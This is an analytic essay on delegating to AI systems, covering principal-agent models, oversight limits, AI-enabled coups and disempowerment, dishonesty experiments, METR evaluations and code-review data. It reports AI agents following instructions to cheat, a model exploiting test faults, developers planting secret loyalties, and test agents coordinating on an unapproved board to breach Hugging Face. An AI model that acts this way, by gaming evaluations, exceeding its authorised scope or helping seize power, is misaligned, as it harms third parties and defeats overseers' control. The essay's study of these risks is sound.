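The minister in the flood example knew that her engineer's bias was 0.1. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that classic delegation models assume this knowledge, which is unrealistic for AI systems. (Gailmard and Patty's model is a partial exception, since their legislature can't tell zealots from slackers.)

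Suppose an AI system that makes no errors replaces the engineer. The minister thinks its bias averages 0.1, but she is unsure, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Her expected loss from full delegation is

E[b²] = 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

This loss is larger than the 0.083 she loses by deciding uninformed, and nine tenths of it comes from not knowing the bias. Greater competence can't reduce it, since the system already makes no errors. In general, her expected loss from full delegation is the square of the average bias, plus the variance of the bias, plus the error variance s², and competence reduces only s². If the average bias stays the same, full delegation becomes worthwhile only when she learns enough about the system to bring the standard deviation of the bias below about 0.27.

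She has options between full delegation and none. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.4, which gives the same average and standard deviation. She could test the system on a past case where she now knows the right amount. Because the system makes no errors, one test reveals its bias, provided it behaves the same way afterwards. She could also limit what it may spend.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
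|---|---|
| Delegate without limits | 0.100 |
| Decide alone | 0.083 |
| Test, then delegate fully or not at all | 0.062 |
| Don't test, but allow only amounts between 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.055 |
| Test, then set the limits to suit the bias | 0.052 |

She needed only an upper limit on the engineer's spending, but she also needs a lower limit for the AI system because it may spend too little. In this example, limits without a test do almost as well as limits with one, but they work only if the system can't bypass them.

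Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more general argument. They first ask when a principal should give an agent unlimited authority to make decisions. If the two have the same values, she should do so only if she is willing to adopt the agent's expectations as her own. If their values may differ, she should do so only if she would agree with all the agent's preferences once she learned what it believed and wanted. No general or central banker could meet that standard either, so the argument applies to giving anyone unlimited authority, not just AI systems.

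Much less is needed for a limited class of decisions. In one of their examples, a principal who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain will be offered a bet on it. The agent always puts the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent, which she considers far too cautious, because she believes that it always rains when the agent says 60 and never when it says 40. If the bet costs 0.50 and pays 1, she expects to gain nothing by deciding herself and 0.25 by delegating. If it costs 0.90, the agent will turn it down even when its forecast is 60. She would take the bet if she knew that forecast, but without it she would turn the bet down too. So she loses nothing by delegating bets on rain, whatever their price, although she and the agent would still disagree about some of them.

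Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's "reach", meaning the kinds of problem it can take on. A system that can negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once will meet opportunities and dangers that no official would. A capable but somewhat biased system may therefore be worth more than a loyal one with few options, and a loyal system may still be a bad choice if its abilities lead it into worse situations. They assume that both parties consistently maximise expected utility, and they concede that neural networks rarely do.

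### Whether a system without interests has an agency problem

Tomašev and colleagues write that most current AI agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda". If so, an AI system might have defects, as a bridge does, but no principal-agent problem.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects the premise that agency problems require conflicting interests. An agent with exactly the principal's incentives may still act against her wishes if the two have different information. This seems to stretch the term "agency problem" too far, because it would then cover an honest mistake that sharing the information could have prevented.

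*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) has a more useful example, a personal AI agent that knows its user's finances and recommends things to buy. The paper defines misconduct by comparing the agent's outputs, regardless of its intentions. The agent misbehaves if, unasked, it recommends more expensive products on average to people it has reason to think are rich. The clearest case is an agent that does so even after the user tells it not to. This reverses the usual information problem, because the principal has given her private information to the agent and pays more as a result.

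*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when several AI agents work together, they gather information that is hard for the principal to observe, and they may act on it without passing it on. The paper also considers AI agents with self-interested goals, though the evidence for such goals so far comes mostly from staged tests.

Comparing the biased engineer with a faulty river gauge resolves part of this dispute. A gauge that always reads 0.1 too high does the minister as much harm as the engineer does if she acts on its reading. She can remove the gauge's error by subtracting 0.1, but if she corrects the engineer's figure, the engineer will notice and exaggerate more. A bias does harm whether or not it comes from a motive, but the models of advice, pay and deterrence apply only if the system's behaviour shifts in response to what the principal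 does. Researchers can test for that without deciding whether the system wants anything.

A system like the gauge can still be a bad delegate. When its bias is uncertain, subtracting the average bias of 0.1 reduces the expected loss only from 0.10 to 0.09, which is worse than deciding without the system's information.

### When the principal cannot follow the agent

A minister who learns afterwards how high the water rose can at least judge the result. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what happens when the agent understands far more than its overseers. Legislatures already delegate to central banks and courts whose members know more than they do. This works because legislators can still monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost argues that if the gap in understanding is large enough, the relationship may reverse, because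 the agent would understand the principal much better than the principal understood the agent.

Rost applies six requirements to a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited role in government: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct it, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. He finds structural failures on four of them. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but he thinks they could not enable citizens to follow the reasons for decisions or to contest those decisions effectively.

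He also argues that checks which are separate today would start to fail together. Suppose a court, an auditor and a legislature each independently catch 80 per cent of harmful decisions. Fewer than 1 per cent get past all three. But if half of the harmful decisions are too complicated for any human to recognise, at least half get through, even with a fourth group of human reviewers.

The best reply is that checking is often easier than doing. People who could not have found a proof can run a program that verifies it, and patients can compare surgeons' survival rates without understanding surgery. Rost accepts that a track record can justify authority, but only if people can assess it for themselves. That is realistic where failures are frequent and show up quickly, but much less realistic for decisions about a pension system or a war, where a failure may come decades later or happen only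 once. A government could limit AI agents to tasks that are easy to verify and reverse, but it would then lose their help with some of the work where their knowledge is most valuable.

### AI in place of officials and soldiers

Rulers have lost a lot of money to their officials. In Dixit's example, a ruler with one easy and one hard province ends up with 13, because he must let an official keep 2 and builds only one road in the hard province. If an AI system reported the terrain truthfully and wanted nothing for itself, he would build three roads in the hard province and keep 17. Even a greedy ruler might therefore build more roads if he could replace his officials with such a system.

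Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems to attract governments. If someone manages to control them, these systems don't take bribes, build up a following or defy orders out of personal conviction. But Kulveit and colleagues think states serve their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, a ruler could live on taxes from AI companies. Olson's argument that a secure ruler looks after his subjects would then fail, because he would no longer get richer when they did and so would have no reason to build them the roads in Dixit's example.

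Citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone planning it. Governments adopt AI because rival states do and because it costs less than staff. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and protests have less effect because the state can run without the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with countries that depend on oil revenue.

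Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument from the history of the welfare state, which he thinks Western governments built partly because they feared revolution. If production and military strength no longer depended on a large population, elites would have less to fear and could gain by undoing reforms such as public education. He presents this as a "tail risk", not a forecast. He adds that if advanced systems turned out to be cheap, AI companies would have less market power, but the danger to democratic institutions would remain.

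Oil states provide mixed support for these arguments. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that arose because a state needed its citizens may outlast that need. Voters who still control their government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their wealth to influence politics before voters can do this. The comparison with oil may also be too reassuring, because AI could replace police and soldiers, while oil can only pay for them.

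*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a faster change. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, who may refuse, as Stasi offices did in 1989. The paper describes three ways around this. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build in secret loyalties that security tests miss. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

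Suppose a coup needs all ten commanders in the capital, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The coup goes ahead with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI system control all ten units, they will all refuse or all obey. With the same 20 per cent chance of refusal, the coup then goes ahead with probability 80 per cent. Copies can also make a country safer, because if a developer reliably trains the system to refuse unlawful orders, all ten units will refuse them. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI in coups, audits for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

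A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to *AI-enabled coups* that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for him, and couldn't easily use people to keep them in check. He might therefore end up handing power to the systems. Dictators face the same problem with competent generals, but it is worse here because the leader is unsure how far the systems' goals differ from his own. The risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway.

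Human discretion has not always protected the public. Officers of the Kwantung Army used theirs to start a war, and most military coups depend on officers who disobey their government. An army of AI systems that obeyed only lawful orders might be safer than an army of people, but someone would have to decide which orders were lawful. If that person staged a coup, the systems would have no conscience of their own that could lead them to refuse.

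### The comparison with imperial China

A leader may also lose control by signing whatever his AI systems put in front of him. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this with three episodes in which Chinese emperors kept the right to decide but intermediaries gained much of the real authority:

- Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse and later punished officials who had contradicted him. Niu likens this to training AI systems on human approval, which can teach them to agree with the user.
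- Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which ones he saw first. Niu's modern counterpart is software that selects documents for an AI system to summarise.
- The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor in 1380. Secretaries later attached a proposed reply to each document, and emperors usually approved it, much as a busy official may approve an AI system's draft.

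The Ming comparison is the most convincing. Suppose an official needs two hours to check a draft properly, 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, and a wrong one causes 20 hours of trouble. Signing without checking causes one hour of trouble on average, which is less than the time needed to check, so the official signs. Each decision is sensible, but the drafter gains real authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded principal.

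The Qin comparison is weaker. Zhao Gao frightened honest officials to protect himself, whereas people acting for the developer reward flattery during training. The developer looks more like a ruler who surrounds himself with yes-men. Emperors also found ways to resist. Ming emperors used palace eunuchs as a counterweight to the secretaries, and Qing emperors had selected officials send them secret reports directly. Niu chose the three episodes to illustrate mechanisms, so they can't show how often emperors lost control.

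Niu also finds that, in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident in a country the year after its government had put more of its services online. A rise of 0.1 in the online services score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. Niu suggests that capable administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them.

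The evidence is very thin. The estimate rests on only 80 observations and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second method produces a significant estimate but can use only six of the countries. The database also covers incidents of all kinds, including those at private companies, so it is a poor measure of what ministries keep quiet. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and concedes that countries with capable administrations may simply be safer.

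Niu wants governments to put some "auditable friction" back into their procedures. Punjab's auditors show that friction can be expensive, so where governments add it matters. A ministry could have officials decide a random one in twenty cases before they see the AI system's draft. This would show how often their decisions differ from the drafts, at a twentieth of the cost of deciding every case by hand.

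## Experiments and incident reports on delegating to AI systems

When a superior tells an official to falsify a tax return, the official may refuse, and the superior then has to find someone else or give up. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested whether AI systems refuse as often as people do, and whether people ask for more dishonesty when they delegate.

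### Asking a machine to cheat

In most of the experiments, a participant saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point he reported. Honest reports bring 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time brings 60. Among people who reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

- Some wrote down what to report for each possible roll. About 75 per cent of them were honest.
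- Some trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports, which were either accurate, sometimes exaggerated or always six. About 50 per cent were honest.
- Some set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15 per cent were honest.

These results come from 597 people. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were much the same.

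People seem to cheat more readily when they don't have to say how. This is a problem for mission command, because a commander who demands results without asking about methods can benefit from things he would be ashamed to order. The dial may exaggerate the effect, because its five settings between the two ends made it easy to choose to be slightly dishonest. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels on the ends, but the settings in between could still have exaggerated the effect.

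In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI system. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't clearly ask for more of it from the AI system. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned money for following them, and to four AI systems: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The people and the AI systems responded differently. The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which people declared income and paid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross.

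Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The AI systems carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. At these rates, if 20 principals asked for full cheating, human agents would comply with five to eight of them and AI systems with 12 to 19.

In terms of the flood example, the AI systems had almost no bias, since they did what their principals wanted. The harm fell on a third party, the Red Cross. Models that count only the principal's loss leave out this harm, just as they leave out the benefit to East German protesters when Stasi offices ignored their orders.

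Warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't stop it. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, attached to the principal's own instructions, worked best. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating less. A developer who relied on specific bans would have to foresee every way users might want to cheat.

Principals may also select against honest systems when they choose an agent. In a supplementary study, principals who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than they chose fully dishonest people. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that cooperative AI agents may at first increase cooperation but could make cooperative people rarer over time, and so reduce demand for such agents.

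The experiments assigned conditions at random, so they are good evidence that the form of the instructions matters. The compliance rates are less likely to hold today, because all four AI systems date from 2024 or earlier. The stakes were only a few cents, and there was no audit or penalty. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could deter a real tax cheat.

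### How long a task an AI agent can complete

The most widely cited measure of AI agents' competence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes; the AI agent is usually several times faster.

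METR warned that its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that uses longer and more open-ended tasks. A press account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

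A principal can't work out from the horizon alone how much time she will save. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that this also depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Suppose a task takes 40 hours by hand and an AI agent succeeds half the time. If checking its work takes 5 hours, and the principal has to do the task herself whenever it fails, she expects to spend 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 hours. If checking takes more than 20 hours, doing the task herself from the start is faster on average.

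The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A principal who could identify beforehand the tasks it always completes would delegate those and hardly need to check them.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human times come from skilled people who were new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a skilled new recruit two hours.

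The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests designed by AI systems useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the idea that verifiability limits what people can safely delegate. Verifiability may also limit what AI systems learn, because it is easier to train them on work that a computer can score.

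When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if those 20 tasks are excluded. METR found that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. In formal models of delegation, competence and bias are separate quantities, but a test score can combine them.

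AI systems do much worse on other tests. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and no system completed any of the legal ones. Safety filters lowered some of the scores. The tasks also came from companies that sell training data to AI developers, and these companies may have had a reason to make the tasks hard.

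### Whether review became the bottleneck

If AI agents produce more work, someone has to check it. Software development provides unusually good evidence about this checking because its tools record every review. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

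The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed at all fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these figures imply roughly the following:

| | Before | After |
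|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved or reviewed by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore did more work than before, but nine times as many changes went through without any human looking at them. Human review capacity didn't keep up, but this didn't limit output much because the company let work bypass review. Similarly, the overloaded principal in Aghion and Tirole's model keeps the right to decide but approves more and more proposals she hasn't studied.

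The company's target may have contributed to this. It measured the number of merged pull requests but not the quality of reviews, much as the treasury in the tax example paid for collections and ignored the land register. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the pieces had become larger, and it was the reviewing that was neglected.

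It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier reviewing may have achieved little, as with the approving auditor in Punjab. But the number of faults can rise a lot even when the share of faulty changes barely moves. Suppose 2 per cent of changes have a serious fault and reviewers who comment catch half the faults in the changes they read. The share of changes that go through with a fault then rises only from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. But because there are 3.1 times as many changes, the number of faults rises from 1.6 to about 5.5 for every 100 original pull requests.

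He and colleagues could not assign AI tools at random. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, using other developers for comparison. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Because the company paid for as much AI use as its developers wanted, the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry.

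#### Other studies of code review

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces of AI. This gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30 per cent. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work in early 2024, before AI agents could have written it, so part of the difference comes from the contributors themselves.

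People with less responsibility for a project may face fewer checks when they use AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them longer. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for size, author and month, but needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8 per cent more rounds, so the reason for the delay is less certain than the delay itself.

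Reviewers also increasingly use AI to help them review. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 89 per cent said they checked whether AI comments were valid. Developers who used AI for review did not complain less about how much they had to review. Interviews suggest that they adopted it because they already had too much to review, so this doesn't show that AI fails to help.

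None of these studies planted known errors to see whether reviewers would find them, so they are better measures of how much people check than of how well they check. He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review. Reviewing a random one in twenty of the 99 changes that no human looked at would also help, and would add only about five reviews.

### What developers report about themselves

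OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how the company's own researchers delegate to AI agents. It estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

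OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Suppose AI agents' success rates stay fixed at 60 per cent on easy tasks and 10 per cent on hard ones. If the share of easy tasks grew from 26 to 72 per cent, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 per cent even though the agents had not improved. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

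The average researcher also ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day. Spending an hour checking each of those days' work would leave little time for anything else. Some researchers told OpenAI that the agents produced poor work that needed close review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

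Figures from real use give a much lower estimate of AI systems' competence than METR's time horizons. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, who may need up to ten times as long as a specialist. Even a tenfold correction would leave METR's figures three to four times too high for this kind of work. The figures from real use are probably the better guide for a principal deciding what to delegate today, although the companies choose what to measure and publish.

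Outside evaluators can check such claims only as far as the developers let them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, on the grounds that it could help competitors. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days for a September evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

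Unlike the approving auditor in Punjab, METR has too little power, because it can't hold up a release and depends on the developers for access. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. That should let them see more, but Anthropic would still decide how long they stay.

### Leaving the authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. It had authorised them to attack targets within the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed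 mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's incident report says that OpenAI, the principal, found four days later, on 20 July, that its own AI agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them. The agents' messages were recorded, but a person reading 70,000 items at one a minute would need 146 working days.

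According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), OpenAI reported another breach on 19 July, this time of its own research infrastructure and also during security tests. One day later, it traced the Hugging Face attack to its AI agents. Contingent delegation works only if the principal learns quickly that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI then temporarily reduced what its systems could do. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The time its staff spent on safety research rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and OpenAI says that growth picked up after its response to the attack. A pause limits the damage while it lasts, but doesn't by itself make the AI agents more likely to respect their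 limits afterwards.

In September, by contrast, OpenAI noticed a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release and shelved the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led it to abandon the planned release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore declined to delegate to the model at all, and before delegation is the safest time to find such a fault. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, about seven weeks after the news of the shelving. We can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or become more willing to accept it.

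Incidents like these show what can happen but not how often, because nobody has published how many comparable runs ended without a breach. Two breaches in a thousand runs would be alarming, while two in ten million might be a lower rate than most ministries achieve with their staff. Published reports also leave out incidents that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself.

About 58 per cent of the 1,200 AI agents in the Hugging Face case joined the attack, but the agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions weren't independent. In an estimate of how often AI agents leave their authorised scope, the attack is therefore closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

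In controlled tests by SemiAnalysis, AI systems broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 computer-security trials. A broken rule can be trivial or serious, and the rate may be different in ordinary work. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI agent leaves its scope in fewer than one run in a thousand, a ministry would need about 3,000 independent runs in a row without a breach, on the kind of work it plans to delegate. It would also have to check each run closely enough to notice a breach.
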